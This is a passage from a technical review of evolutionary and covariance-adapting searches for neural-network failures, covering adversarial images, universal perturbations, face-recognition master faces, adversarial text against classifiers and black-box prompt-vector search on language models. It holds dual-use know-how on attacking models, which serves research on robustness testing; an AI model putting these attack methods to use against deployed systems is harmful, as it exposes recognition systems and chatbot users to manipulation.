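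MAP-Elites has already been used to generate images that fool neural networks, as *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017) notes. Its main drawback is that it needs many evaluations. In *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, Mouret (2018) argues that elites tend to share many traits and so occupy a small part of the search space, and that a better way of generating candidates could exploit this.

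*Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space* (Fontaine, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2019) introduces CMA-ME, which generates the candidates with several CMA-ES searches that fill one shared archive. In one version, each search ranks candidates that fill empty cells above those that improve on an existing elite, so the covariance stretches toward places where the archive is still growing. When no candidate in a batch changes the archive, the search restarts from a random elite.

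Sampling from a fixed, round distribution can have trouble filling an archive. Suppose the feature is the average of 100 variables, each between 0 and 1. Nearly all random points have an average between 0.42 and 0.58, because high and low values cancel out. A search that keeps moving in one direction can reach averages much further outside that range. In tests of this type, CMA-ME filled nearly twice as much of the archive as MAP-Elites. In the card game Hearthstone, it also found strategies that won 15% more games.

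These gains do not show the effect of the covariance alone, because CMA-ME also has a moving mean, an adaptive step size and a different ranking rule. In addition, Fontaine and colleagues were looking for good solutions, not classifier failures.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2022), in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing*, describe three weaknesses of CMA-ME: it leaves promising areas too early, struggles when the score is flat and does badly with coarse grids. Their replacement, CMA-MAE, gives each cell a threshold t that rises gradually. A candidate with score f counts as an improvement of f − t, and an accepted candidate changes the threshold to

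$$t' = (1-\alpha)\,t + \alpha f .$$

Suppose a cell has threshold t = 0 and a candidate scores 0.8. If α = 0.1, the first visit counts as an improvement of 0.8 and raises t to 0.08. A second candidate with the same score still counts as an improvement of 0.72, so the search stays in the area for a while before gradually moving on. If α = 1, the second candidate counts as no improvement. *Training Diverse High-Dimensional Controllers by Scaling Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2022) explains that CMA-MAE behaves like CMA-ME at this setting and like plain CMA-ES when thresholds never rise.

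The gradual threshold should help when a test can only pass or fail, a situation that *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes for learned control policies. All failures then have the same score, but those in rarely visited cells still count as larger improvements. In *Multi-Objective Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing*, Zhao (2025) extends the method to several scores at once, such as the difficulty and realism of a game map.

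A search can also find varied failures without learning a covariance. *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (2024) used a genetic algorithm to find varied images of city streets that caused failures, and reported that random sampling produced far less variety. More elaborate guidance can also fail to help. Calamita, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *From Admission to Retention*, tried to pick elites whose offspring were likely to last in the archive. In tests on a simulated arm and walking robots, a moderate preference for these elites did no better than picking at random, and a strong preference did worse.

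### Paths between failures

An archive collects separate points. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MoCo-EA*, asked whether such points are connected. They ran a standard gradient attack twice on the same image from different random starts, which gave two successful changes, δ₁ and δ₂. They then joined these with a curve,

$$B(t) = (1-t)^2\,\delta_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\delta_c + t^2\,\delta_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

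and used gradients to adjust the control point δ_c until the loss was high along the whole curve. Finally, they tested 50 points on each curve, pulling any that broke the size limit back within it.

For single images, essentially every point on the curves fooled the network, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On ImageNet, straight lines between the two changes worked almost as well, fooling the network at 97.6% to 100% of points, depending on how Kim and colleagues measured the size of a change. Under a given size limit, failures around one image therefore often seem to form a broad region, or at least one that is easy to cross.

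Curves worked much better than straight lines when one change had to fool the network on two images. Kim and colleagues took δ₁ from an attack on the first image and δ₂ from an attack on the second. With two ImageNet pictures of the same class and a limit on each pixel value, 35.0% of points on the straight line fooled the network on both images, compared with 98.9% on the curve. On the straight line, the network failed on each image at about two-thirds of the points, presumably those nearer the change found for that image, so the two stretches would overlap on about a third of the line. Bending the curve probably helped because it reached changes that work on both images.

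Kim and colleagues offer a geometric intuition for the connections, though they say it is not a proof. Many networks are made of linear pieces, each covering a convex part of the input space. If two failures lie in the same piece and receive the same wrong label, the network scores that label higher than the correct one along the whole line between them. This is not guaranteed for failures that have different wrong labels or lie in different pieces.

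The experiments were narrow, with 25 cases in each setting and only images of cats and dogs. A curve shows that two failures are connected, but not how wide the region is, and connections between pixel changes don't show whether failures at different camera positions are connected.

MoCo-EA is an evolutionary attack that uses these curves to combine two candidates. On CIFAR-10, with a limit on each pixel value, it succeeded on every image with an average of 628 forward runs of the network. A conventional evolutionary attack succeeded on 93.3% and needed 12,329. But MoCo-EA also uses the network's gradients, so it is not a black-box search, and it does not use CMA-ES.

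Kim and colleagues report that changes along the curve also fool the network on other images more often than the two endpoints do. On CIFAR-10, at least one of the 50 points on the curve fooled the network on 34.7% of new images, compared with 20.3% for an average endpoint. The first figure is based on 50 attempts per image, so it is fairer to compare averages. An average point on the curve succeeded on about 25% of the images, an advantage of about five percentage points.

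### Failures that many inputs share

A universal perturbation is a single change that makes a network fail on many different images. Willmott, Sahu and colleagues (2021), in *You Only Query Once*, search for one without querying the same image twice, since a defender might notice a stream of nearly identical queries. Their method, YOQO, uses CMA-ES to design a small square and tiles the image with it. For ImageNet, the square has 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, so the search has only 27 variables and 378 distinct covariance entries.

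YOQO tests each candidate on a fresh batch of images. A candidate's score therefore depends partly on how easily the network is fooled on those images, which makes the rankings noisy. A second method, YOQT, allows two queries per image and measures slopes much as ZOO does, adding a small fixed pattern in one query and subtracting it in the other. Both queries use the same image, so most of the image's effect on the score cancels out. YOQT estimates a gradient from many such pairs and learns no covariance, which makes it the closest method here to a coordinate-wise competitor. The table shows how often the finished perturbations fooled networks on new images.

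| Network | YOQO (CMA-ES) | YOQT (fixed patterns) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 83.6% | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-10 network | 74.1% | 75.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 67.5% | 71.5% |
| ResNet-101 | 61.0% | 64.6% |
| VGG-16 | 67.5% | 76.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 72.4% | 64.1% |
| InceptionV3 | 22.0% | 45.8% |

The fixed patterns did better on six of the seven networks, but they had twice as many queries on the same number of images and, on ImageNet, a larger square of 192 variables. The result therefore does not settle whether covariance adaptation helps, though it does show that a small number of variables is not enough to give CMA-ES an advantage.

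The gap was wider in targeted attacks. Willmott and colleagues tried to make ResNet-50 label every image "ocarina". YOQO needed 1,200 variables and 40 million queries to succeed on 20.6% of images, while YOQT succeeded on 44.5% with four million queries.

Another kind of shared failure is the master face, which a recognition system accepts as many different people. Friedlander and colleagues looked for single master faces and for sets of nine that together match as many people as possible. After finding one face, their program removes everyone that face matches and restarts the search among the rest, so later searches gain nothing by matching the same people again.

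Friedlander and colleagues' best sets of nine faces matched 63.9% of the people in a standard collection on an older recognition system, Dlib, and about 44% on two others. On three newer systems, they matched between 6% and 9%. Splitting the people into nine groups first and finding a face for each group worked less well, matching 51.4% on Dlib. The generator was essential to these results. In Dlib's internal representation of faces, nine ideal points would match 91.6% of people, but when a simple network turned those points back into pictures, the best picture matched only about 2%.

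Master faces seem to exploit weaknesses of particular systems. In *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022) tested published master faces on six newer systems they had not been optimised for. With each system set to accept an ordinary impostor once in 1,000 attempts, the master faces matched at most 0.31% of people on average, and their similarity scores looked much like those of ordinary strangers. Friedlander and colleagues optimised nine faces for MagFace, one of the six systems, and together these matched 8.6% of people, or about 1% per face. MagFace therefore still has such weaknesses, but an attacker has to search for them there.

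## What changes when the input is text

Pixel values, tile signs and camera settings are numbers, so a search can change them by small amounts. Text consists of tokens, which a tester can only swap, add or remove. To apply CMA-ES to text, testers usually search over embeddings, the vectors a model uses to represent tokens, and hope these behave like pixels. This approach depends on four assumptions that hold fairly well for images but much less well for text.

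### What the analogy assumes

CMA-ES works best when small moves have small effects, because a slight improvement then shows which direction to search for a larger one. In text, the smallest possible move is a whole token, and its effect can be large. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which BERT, a widely used language model, classified one sentence as following from another with 92% confidence. After the second sentence's full stop was replaced with the letter "g", BERT gave a different answer with 58% confidence. Many other swaps barely change the scores, so a search over text can still make gradual progress, but it cannot control the size of its steps.

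The analogy also requires every sampled point to be a valid input, but almost no point in embedding space corresponds to a token. Even among real words, few are similar enough to the original to replace it. In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) counted neighbours among 65,713 word embeddings, defining neighbours as words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. Words had 0.72 neighbours on average, and those with at least one neighbour averaged 2.63, so about 73% of the words had none.

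A covariance matrix combines steps from many generations, taken at different points in the search space. This helps only if a direction that worked at one point still works at the next. In an image, brightening a patch of sky has much the same effect before and after other small changes. Some embedding directions also carry over, such as the one from singular to plural nouns in many word embeddings, but the embedding space around one token can differ greatly from the space around another.

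In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested whether tokens lie on a single smooth surface by counting the tokens within a given distance of each token. If the tokens lay evenly on a flat sheet, doubling the distance would quadruple the count, and in d dimensions it would multiply the count by 2^d. Around the token "#" in GPT-2, the count grew as if the tokens filled about 53 dimensions. The dimension differed around other tokens, and Robinson and colleagues rejected a single smooth surface for all four language models they tested. Two of the models, Llemma 7B and Mistral 7B, have identical token lists but irregularities at different tokens. These results are indirect evidence because they concern the layout of the tokens and not the loss, but they suggest that a direction with many tokens along it in one place may have none in another.

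Finally, the size of a change should track how much the meaning changes. For images, a limit on pixel changes achieves this tolerably well. In text, words with nearby embeddings appear in similar contexts but don't necessarily have similar meanings. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) reports attacks that replaced "Melbourne" with other Australian cities, and one that changed "Wednesday" to "Thursday" in a news report. Such words are close in embedding space, but swapping them makes the text false.

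### Three tokens in two dimensions

Suppose a classifier correctly labels "a good film" as positive, and the search may replace "good". To keep the example small, let there be only three tokens, with invented embeddings and scores:

| Token | Embedding | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| good | (0, 0) | 0.95 |
| decent | (2, 0) | 0.70 |
| solid | (0, 4) | 0.30 |

The classifier misclassifies "A solid film", which is praise. The search is meant to lower the probability of "positive", and the program snaps every sampled point to the nearest token before running the model. The search starts from "good", which borders "decent" at x₁ = 1 and "solid" at x₂ = 2.

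With a step size of 0.3, nearly all the candidates map back to "good" and score 0.95. A batch of six contains a different token only about once in 390 generations. In the other generations all the candidates tie, so CMA-ES updates its mean and covariance at random.

A larger step size makes other tokens reachable but can lead the search to the wrong one. With a step size of 1, nearly two thirds of batches of six include "decent" and about one in eight includes "solid". The first batch with a better token than "good" therefore usually contains "decent", and the mean moves toward it. Candidates that snap back to "good" now rank last, so selection favours those well inside the region that snaps to "decent". If the step size has dropped to 0.5 by the time the mean reaches "decent", fewer than four candidates in a million will snap to "solid". The search then stays at "decent", even though the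 classifier still gives the right label.

Ties can also make the covariance collapse. Under random rankings, an update leaves a variance unchanged on average, but gains and losses compound. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original variance. Over many generations, the variances therefore tend to shrink toward zero, and the smaller spread produces still more ties.

### Thousands of dimensions

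Real embeddings have many more dimensions than this, which makes crossing a border harder. Robinson and colleagues give 4,096 for Mistral 7B. Suppose the nearest other token is at distance 1 and the search samples with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every dimension. The typical step then has length 0.1 × √4,096 = 6.4, but almost all of that length is at right angles to the direction of any particular token. To snap to a token at distance 1, the sample has to move at least 0.5 toward it, which is five standard deviations. Even with 50,000 tokens, the sample snaps back to its starting token at least 98% of the time.

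If most tokens were about distance 1 apart, doubling the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.2 would probably change most positions in the text at once. A search that samples with the same standard deviation in every direction would then have only a narrow range of step sizes between those that change almost nothing and those that rewrite the text. Distances between real tokens vary, which should widen that range somewhat.

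The covariance matrix also becomes very large. A passage of 20 tokens with 4,096 numbers each has 81,920 variables and 3.4 billion distinct covariance entries. Searching in a smaller embedding space reduces both counts. *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* (2023), which describes snapping to the nearest token, notes that the embeddings can be smaller and need not come from the model under attack. With 50 dimensions per token, the same passage has 1,000 variables, but candidates can still tie because different ones can snap to the same tokens.

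### Keeping the search from collapsing

A margin guarantees every option a minimum probability, so the distribution can't settle completely on one. Researchers first used margins to stop yes-or-no variables from getting stuck at one value, and later adapted them to CMA-ES for integer variables. Hamano, Nomura and colleagues (2025) explain in *CatCMA with Margin* that when the spread of a Gaussian becomes small compared with the gap between two integers, every sample rounds to the same integer.

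Uchida, Hamano and colleagues (2024), in *CMA-ES for Discrete and Mixed-Variable Optimization on Sets of Points*, extended this to points scattered irregularly in space, which is also how token embeddings are arranged. Their program snaps each sample to the nearest permitted point, evaluates it there, and updates the Gaussian using the unsnapped samples. It then looks at each neighbouring point and finds the midpoint between that neighbour and the mean m. Let

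$$\xi = \frac{\text{midpoint} - m}{\sigma}, \qquad d = \sqrt{\xi^{\mathsf T} C^{-1} \xi}.$$

Here d is the distance to the midpoint, measured in standard deviations. The chance that a sample goes at least that far in that direction is p = Φ(−d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If p is below the margin α, the program stretches the covariance toward the neighbour:

$$C \leftarrow C + \frac{d^2 - \gamma^2}{d^2 \gamma^2}\, \xi \xi^{\mathsf T}, \qquad \gamma = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha).$$

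This makes d equal to γ, and so p equal to α. The margin starts at 1/(λN), where λ is the number of candidates and N is the number of variables. The program adjusts the margin during the run to keep the neighbours' average probability near that value.

In the three-token example, six candidates and two variables give a margin of 1/12. The correction raises the standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.72 toward "decent" and to 1.45 toward "solid". About 40% of batches now include "solid", so the search should find the failure within a few generations.

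The correction works here because it fits the distribution to the positions of the tokens. The distribution is twice as long in one direction because "solid" is twice as far away as "decent", regardless of the loss. Whenever the margin is active, the shape of the covariance therefore depends partly on where the alternative tokens are, and not only on which changes have lowered the loss.

Uchida and colleagues compared their corrected version of CMA-ES with ordinary CMA-ES on three standard functions. Each search space consisted of several sets of points, and a solution combined one point from each set. Both methods snapped their samples to the nearest points. On the problems with 20 or 30 variables, ordinary CMA-ES found the best combination in one of 300 runs, while the corrected version found it in 298. The ordinary runs usually ended because the distribution had become too narrow in some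 direction. With ten variables, ordinary CMA-ES succeeded in 0% to 44% of runs, depending on the function and the sets.

The margin fixes the collapse, but a coordinate-wise search would have solved some of these problems much faster. The sphere function, for example, is a sum of squares, so the best point in one set does not depend on the choices in the others. A program can try every point in one set, keep the best, and move on to the next. The table compares the number of evaluations this search needs with the number the corrected CMA-ES used on the sphere, where it succeeded in every run.

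| Search space | Combinations | Corrected CMA-ES, mean evaluations | One set at a time, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 sets of 10 points | 100,000 | 1,611 | 50 |
| 10 sets of 10 points | 10 billion | 3,812 | 100 |
| 15 sets of 10 points | 10¹⁵ | 9,456 | 150 |
| 2 sets of 40 points | 1,600 | 213 | 80 |
| 4 sets of 40 points | 2.56 million | 766 | 160 |
| 6 sets of 40 points | 4.1 billion | 2,107 | 240 |

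The same shortcut works on the ellipsoid, another of the three functions. It can fail on the Rosenbrock function, where variables in different sets interact, so the corrected CMA-ES may have a real advantage there.

These sets, with 10 or 40 points in two or five dimensions, were also much simpler than a language model's token list. In thousands of dimensions, a token probably borders a large share of the other tokens, so the program might have to check tens of thousands of neighbours for every position in the text.

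### A probability for each token

A search can avoid snapping by learning how likely each token should be at each position. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) stores these probabilities in a table with one row per position and one column per token, and draws each token independently of the others. It adjusts the table with the model's gradients, so it is not a black-box attack.

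A black-box search can instead learn the probabilities from rankings. The method of Hamano and colleagues, which handles tokens as "categories", moves them in the direction

$$G = \sum_i w_i\,(c_i - q),$$

where q holds the current probabilities, cᵢ has a 1 for each token that the i-th best candidate used and 0 elsewhere, and w contains the ranking weights. Suppose the three tokens start with a probability of 1/3 each, and the two selected candidates, with equal weights, used "decent" and "solid". Then G is −0.33 for "good" and +0.17 for each of the others. With a step of 0.3, the probabilities become 0.23, 0.38 and 0.38. (The actual method also adapts the length of the step.)

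Every candidate is now valid text, and it doesn't matter where the tokens lie in embedding space. But success with "decent" therefore gives the search no information about similar words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 10,000 queries, the search would leave at least 80% of the tokens untried at any given position. In practice it needs a shortlist of tokens, perhaps from an embedding or another language model, and the quality of that shortlist may matter more than how well the search learns.

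The token probabilities also need a minimum, called a margin, because a token whose probability reaches zero can never be sampled again. The program raises any probability below the margin and takes the difference from the others. According to *CatCMA* (2024), too large a margin stalls the search, while a small margin works well with few variables but leads to stagnation with many.

For a passage with 20 positions and a shortlist of 50 tokens for each, a minimum probability of 0.001 per token limits the most probable token at each position to 95.1%. At most 37% of candidates would then use the most probable token at all 20 positions. A minimum of 0.0001 raises this limit to 91%, but a token at the minimum appears at its position only once in 10,000 candidates on average, which could be the whole query budget.

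A search of this kind retains little of CMA-ES. Without continuous or integer variables, the method of Hamano and colleagues reduces to an existing algorithm called the adaptive stochastic natural gradient, according to *cmaes* (2024), which describes a software library that includes the method. That algorithm still uses ranked candidates to improve a sampling distribution, but it has no Gaussian or covariance matrix.

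### What independent probabilities leave out

Drawing each token separately ignores the correlations that a full covariance matrix is meant to capture. Suppose a review says "very good", and the search can change "very" to "not" and "good" to "bad". Making both changes gives "not bad", which is still praise, though fainter. Suppose the classifier wrongly labels it negative. Either change alone gives "not good" or "very bad", which reverses the meaning, so the search ranks those two last.

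Ideally, the search would change both words of "very good" to get "not bad", or change neither. But if the program draws the two words independently, choosing "not" and "bad" with probability one half each, on average half the candidates will be "not good" or "very bad". No choice of separate probabilities can produce an even mix of only "very good" and "not bad".

The search may never get that far. If "not" and "bad" each start at 10%, only 1% of candidates contain both, so about four-fifths of batches of 20 have no "not bad". If the search selects the better half of such a batch, it will normally keep only copies of "very good". The probabilities of both new words then fall, even though together they would fool the classifier.

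Storing a probability for every pair of tokens at every pair of positions would solve this, but it would take a lot of memory. Twenty positions form 190 pairs, and with 50,000 tokens each pair of positions has 2.5 billion combinations. That makes 475 billion numbers, or 3.8 terabytes at eight bytes each. A shortlist of 50 tokens per position reduces this to 475,000 numbers, which are easy to store but still hard to learn, because a budget of 10,000 queries would test each combination only about four times on average, and the rest of the text would vary between those tests.

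A Gaussian over embeddings needs fewer numbers than the full table of pairs, which had 3.4 billion in the earlier example, because it stores correlations between directions rather than between individual tokens. This requires assuming that moving in a given direction has a similar effect from any starting point, which is doubtful because the tokens are arranged irregularly.

### Tests on text classifiers

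The main tests of learned and fixed searches on text classifiers show how much a learned distribution or an estimated direction helps, though they did not include CMA-ES. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) compares two ways of choosing which words to change and what to replace them with. Greedy Attack first masks each word in turn to find which ones matter most to the classifier. Then, at each of the most important positions in turn, it tries every word from a list of the 500 most common and keeps the best. Changing two words in a film review of average length (326 words) takes about 1,326 queries.

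Gumbel Attack trains two neural networks beforehand, one to pick which positions to change and one to give a probability for each replacement word. It can then attack a new text without querying the classifier. On film reviews, changing two words lowered the classifier's accuracy by 75% with Greedy Attack and 25% with Gumbel Attack. Greedy Attack also did best on the other two classifiers. One of them took individual characters as input, and changing five characters reduced its accuracy to that of random guessing among four news topics.

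Gumbel Attack was the fastest method tested, even counting its training time. However, Yang and colleagues trained it mostly with the target's gradients, an advantage that a black-box search lacks. It also learned from a large collection of texts and did not adapt to the one under attack, whereas CMA-ES starts a new search for each input.

People were much less confused than the classifiers. Yang and colleagues showed workers 200 film reviews on which both attacks had succeeded. The workers' accuracy fell by 10.5% for Greedy Attack and 7.5% for Gumbel Attack. Some of the changes therefore affected the apparent meaning, which is unsurprising when any common word can replace any other.

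Three years later, Berger and colleagues tried to carry the gradient estimates of ZOO over to text. Their method, DiscreteZOO, picks an important word, tries a sample of its neighbours in embedding space, and measures how much each one changes the loss. It combines these measurements into a direction:

$$e' = e - \lambda\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal N|}\sum_{k\in\mathcal N}\frac{f(e_k)-f(e)}{\lVert e_k-e\rVert}\,u_k .$$

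Here e is the current word's embedding, 𝒩 is the set of sampled neighbours, u_k is the unit vector toward neighbour k, f is the function to minimise, and λ sets the length of the step. The program replaces the result with the nearest word. It accepts a sampled neighbour immediately if that neighbour changes the label.

Berger and colleagues attacked BERT classifiers for film reviews and for SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the model decides whether the second follows from the first. In one setting, replacements had to be very similar to the original word, keep its part of speech and leave the sentence similar overall. In the other, the attacks could use any of the 50 nearest words. These are the results for film reviews:

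| Method | Success with constraints | Success without | Mean queries without | Words changed without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search over all positions | 20.6% | 100% | 1,112 | 9.2% |
| Genetic algorithm | 19.4% | 99.6% | 2,579 | 10.3% |
| Important words first, best neighbour for each | 17.8% | 99.6% | 154 | 16.6% |
| DiscreteZOO | 20.4% | 97.9% | 119 | 17.8% |
| Random neighbours, repeated | 17.3% | 98.7% | 16 | 37.5% |
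| Farthest neighbour, one pass | 12.3% | 78.3% | 11 | 27.1% |

The constraints made a far larger difference than the choice of method. They permitted so few replacements that DiscreteZOO could usually try all of them, so a search direction gave it no further information. Without constraints, almost every method worked. Berger and colleagues conclude that simple heuristics are enough, and that these tests are too easy without constraints and too restrictive with them to compare search methods.

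Repeated random replacement used 16 queries where greedy search used 1,112, but it changed about four times as many words. A tester who wants the text to stay readable may prefer greedy search despite the extra queries.

The best comparison for DiscreteZOO is the method that also starts with the most important words but then picks the best neighbour. DiscreteZOO needed 23% fewer queries without constraints, but its success rate was slightly lower. The reduction in queries may not come from the estimated direction, because DiscreteZOO sampled at most 25 neighbours per word while the other method could try 50.

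### Tests from 2026

Singh and colleagues returned to population search with GAversary, a genetic algorithm that combines and mutates lists of word replacements. They compared it with BAE, which generates replacements with a language model, and A2T, which uses gradients to rank the words. On film reviews, GAversary lowered the accuracy of an older convolutional classifier from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE lowered it to 27.6% and A2T to 44.3%. On BERT, GAversary lowered accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5%, with an average of 133 queries.

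GAversary did not require the new text to stay similar to the original, and it changed nearly twice as many words as the others, so its lead may come partly from this freedom. Comparing it with the earlier random search and with greedy search shows no clear benefit from using a population. Both studies attacked BERT on the same collection of reviews. GAversary's result corresponds to success on about 77% of the reviews that BERT originally classified correctly, while random replacement succeeded on 98.7% with 16 queries in Berger and colleagues' unconstrained test. Random replacement changed 37.5% of the words, compared with 20.7% for GAversary, but greedy search succeeded every time and changed only 9.2%.

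Its query counts are also hard to reconcile with its design. Building a first population of 20 takes 100 replacements, and each replacement runs the model to compare several words. An average of 133 queries, or 92 on the convolutional classifier, is possible only if many attacks end before that population is complete.

RL-ATTACK provides better evidence that learning a distribution can help. It uses BERT to propose replacements for each position. During training, it changes randomly chosen words in many texts, measures how far the target model's confidence in the correct label falls, and raises the probability of replacements that caused large falls. To attack a new text, it finds the three most influential tokens and greedily tries the 40 most likely replacements for each.

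Chen and colleagues also ran the attack with an untrained BERT, which proposes words that fit the context but has learned nothing about the target. They made this comparison on SNLI and two versions of MNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts.

| Texts | Accuracy after attack, untrained | Accuracy after attack, trained | Mean queries, untrained | Mean queries, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
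| SNLI | 5.7% | 2.0% | 18 | 13 |
| MNLI, matched | 3.0% | 0.9% | 14 | 15 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 2.1% | 0.8% | 32 | 16 |

In all three tests, the trained version left fewer than half as many texts correctly classified as the untrained version did. But the untrained version was already very effective, so most of the success came from BERT's ready-made proposals and the greedy search.

The query counts leave out training, which also requires running the target. Chen and colleagues reply that they train against models that take little compute to run offline. If training took 100,000 queries, for example, the attack would save that many after about 6,250 texts on mismatched MNLI, at 16 queries per text, and after 20,000 texts on SNLI, at five per text. On matched MNLI, it would never make up for the training queries, although it would still succeed more often.

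RL-ATTACK trains on many texts, so it doesn't have to learn a distribution from the few queries available for one input. Its network takes the whole original text as input, so the probabilities at one position can depend on the words around it. Given that text, though, the network proposes each replacement independently of the others. Any coordination between replacements has to come from the greedy search, which tests each new word with the earlier changes in place.

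## Searching for failures of language models

No published study appears to have used CMA-ES to find text that makes a language model fail. Researchers have used CMA-ES to make language models more accurate, and they have used other evolutionary methods to look for failures, so the evidence about covariance adaptation is indirect.

A classifier fails when it returns the wrong label, but a chatbot has no single correct reply to return. The tester therefore needs a program that scores replies, for example by how insulting they are. The search looks for changes to the prompt, the text the model responds to, that raise this score. The prompt can be changed in three ways, which need different kinds of access to the model.

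| What the search changes | What the tester needs | Possible through a text-only interface |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors that take the place of token embeddings | A copy of the model, or a server that accepts vectors | No |
| A sequence of tokens | A list of tokens and a score for the output | Yes |
| A whole prompt in ordinary language | A score for the output and, usually, a second language model to rewrite prompts | Yes |

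Since such vectors rarely correspond to any text, an ordinary user may have no way to trigger a failure that they cause.

### Tuning vectors with CMA-ES

*Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2022) used CMA-ES to improve RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 model with 355 million parameters that fills in missing words. To classify a film review, the program adds "It was" and a blank, then compares the model's scores for "great" and "bad" in the blank. CMA-ES searches for 50 vectors that make the classification more accurate when placed before the review.

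Each vector has 1,024 numbers, which makes 51,200 variables. Sun and colleagues search over only 500 numbers, z, and convert them with

$$p = p_0 + A z .$$

Here p₀ is a starting prompt and A is a random matrix that stays fixed throughout the search. Tiling an image works the same way, except that the columns of a tiling matrix are based on knowledge about images, while the columns of A are random.

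The search drew 20 candidates per generation and called the model 8,000 times. Each call ran it on all the training examples, 16 per class, so a task with two classes required 256,000 runs on individual texts.

CMA-ES averaged 73.0% across seven tasks, compared with 63.5% when Adam tuned the vectors using gradients and 78.9% when Adam trained the whole model. The abstract's claim that CMA-ES is better than training the whole model is true only of a version that averaged 83.9%. In that version, the vectors for three tasks were first trained on a large extra dataset, which the whole-model training did not use.

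Adam lowered the training loss faster than CMA-ES in both tasks where Sun and colleagues compared the two methods' progress. But Adam did worse on new texts, and they suspect this was because it overfitted the few training examples. CMA-ES's better performance on new texts would not help a tester who wants a single failing input, since that input doesn't have to work on anything else.

Learned correlations can explain little of the result. At Hansen's default rates, 400 generations with 500 variables replace about 1.6% of the covariance matrix.

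### Searching without the random subspace

The argument for searching only 500 dimensions is that few directions in the full space matter. Cai, Huang and He (2026), in *Projection-Free Evolution Strategies for Continuous Prompt Search*, tested this on RoBERTa-Large. They computed the gradient of the loss at 5,000 random prompts and estimated how many dimensions these gradients fill. The estimate never rose much above 250, however long the prompt was. (Such estimates tend to be too low when the true dimension is high, so the real number may be larger.)

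Even if good prompts form a low-dimensional set, a random subspace may not contain any of them. The set may be curved, like the handrail of a spiral staircase, which is one-dimensional but does not fit in any flat plane. Even if a suitable flat subspace exists, a random one will probably miss most of it. *Black-box Prompt Tuning with Subspace Learning* (2023), an earlier alternative, learns the subspace instead.

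Cai and colleagues compared running CMA-ES in the full space with running it in a random 500-dimensional subspace. They shortened the prompt to five vectors, or 5,120 numbers, so that standard CMA-ES could search the full space. Each search started from the same prompt and used 10,000 evaluations. The full-space search reached a lower training loss on all seven tasks. For example, on a task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, the loss was 0.007 in the full space and 0.031 in the subspace.

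At default settings, the full-space search would have replaced only about 0.02% of its covariance matrix, compared with about 2% for the subspace search. The full-space search did better despite adapting its covariance less, presumably because it could move in more directions.

The two solutions were about equally far from the starting prompt, and about 1.4 times that distance from each other. Two searches that move the same distance at right angles would end up about this far apart, and in thousands of dimensions most independent searches move nearly at right angles. The distances are therefore weak evidence for Cai and colleagues' conclusion that improving the subspace solution could take more effort than searching the full space from the start.

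They then dropped covariance adaptation altogether. Their main method, SaES, samples from a round Gaussian in the full space and gives each candidate a slightly different step size. It averages both the positions and the step sizes of the best candidates. The typical change in step size is about 1/τ, where

$$\tau = \sqrt{2d} .$$

With all 51,200 variables, τ is 320 and the step size typically changes by 0.3% per candidate. Cai and colleagues set d to 500 instead, which raises the typical change to about 3%. On most tasks, SaES then needed at most 5,000 evaluations to reach a training loss similar to that of CMA-ES in the random subspace.

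This is the closest comparison to a fixed-covariance test on a language model, and the method without a covariance performed about as well as the other. However, it also searched a larger space, which may have compensated for the lack of a covariance.

On new texts, SaES did slightly worse than CMA-ES on five of the seven tasks. Cai and colleagues then added a term to the loss that rewards the model for giving more probability to the permitted answers. SaES then beat CMA-ES on all seven tasks, reaching 90.4% accuracy on film reviews compared with 88.0%. But they didn't add the term to CMA-ES, and they report the weight of the term that worked best for each task. The term also improved a method based on gradient estimates on all seven tasks, so it probably accounts for much of the gain. On OPT-6.7B, a larger model from 2022, SaES with the term beat CMA-ES on six tasks.

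### Prompt vectors for an image generator

*Evolutionary Optimization Trumps Adam Optimization on Embedding Space Exploration* (Pereira Neto, Correia and Machado, 2025) compared diagonal CMA-ES with Adam on SDXL Turbo, a 2023 image generator. Both methods changed the vectors that represent a prompt. One program scored how attractive the image was, and another scored how well it matched the original prompt. The table shows average scores over 36 prompts.

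| What the search maximised | Before the search | Adam | Diagonal CMA-ES | Prompts on which CMA-ES did best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness | 5.75 | 7.21 | 8.01 | 33 of 36 |
| Match with the prompt | 0.278 | 0.333 | 0.395 | 34 of 36 |

When the search gave both scores equal weight, CMA-ES did best on all 36 prompts. It generated 2,000 images per prompt in about 15 minutes, and Adam had the same time on average. CMA-ES used less than half as much graphics memory as Adam because it computes no gradients.

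The learned variances probably contributed little. Pereira Neto and colleagues note that such embeddings can have tens of thousands of dimensions, and with at least 10,000 variables, 100 generations at the default rates would replace no more than about 3% of each variance. CMA-ES also started with a wide spread of candidates, while Adam moved in small steps from the original prompt. The experiment did not include random search or a version with fixed variances.

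When CMA-ES maximised attractiveness alone, the match with the prompt fell by 17%. A search for failures can similarly find outputs that raise the score but are not the kind of failure the tester was looking for.

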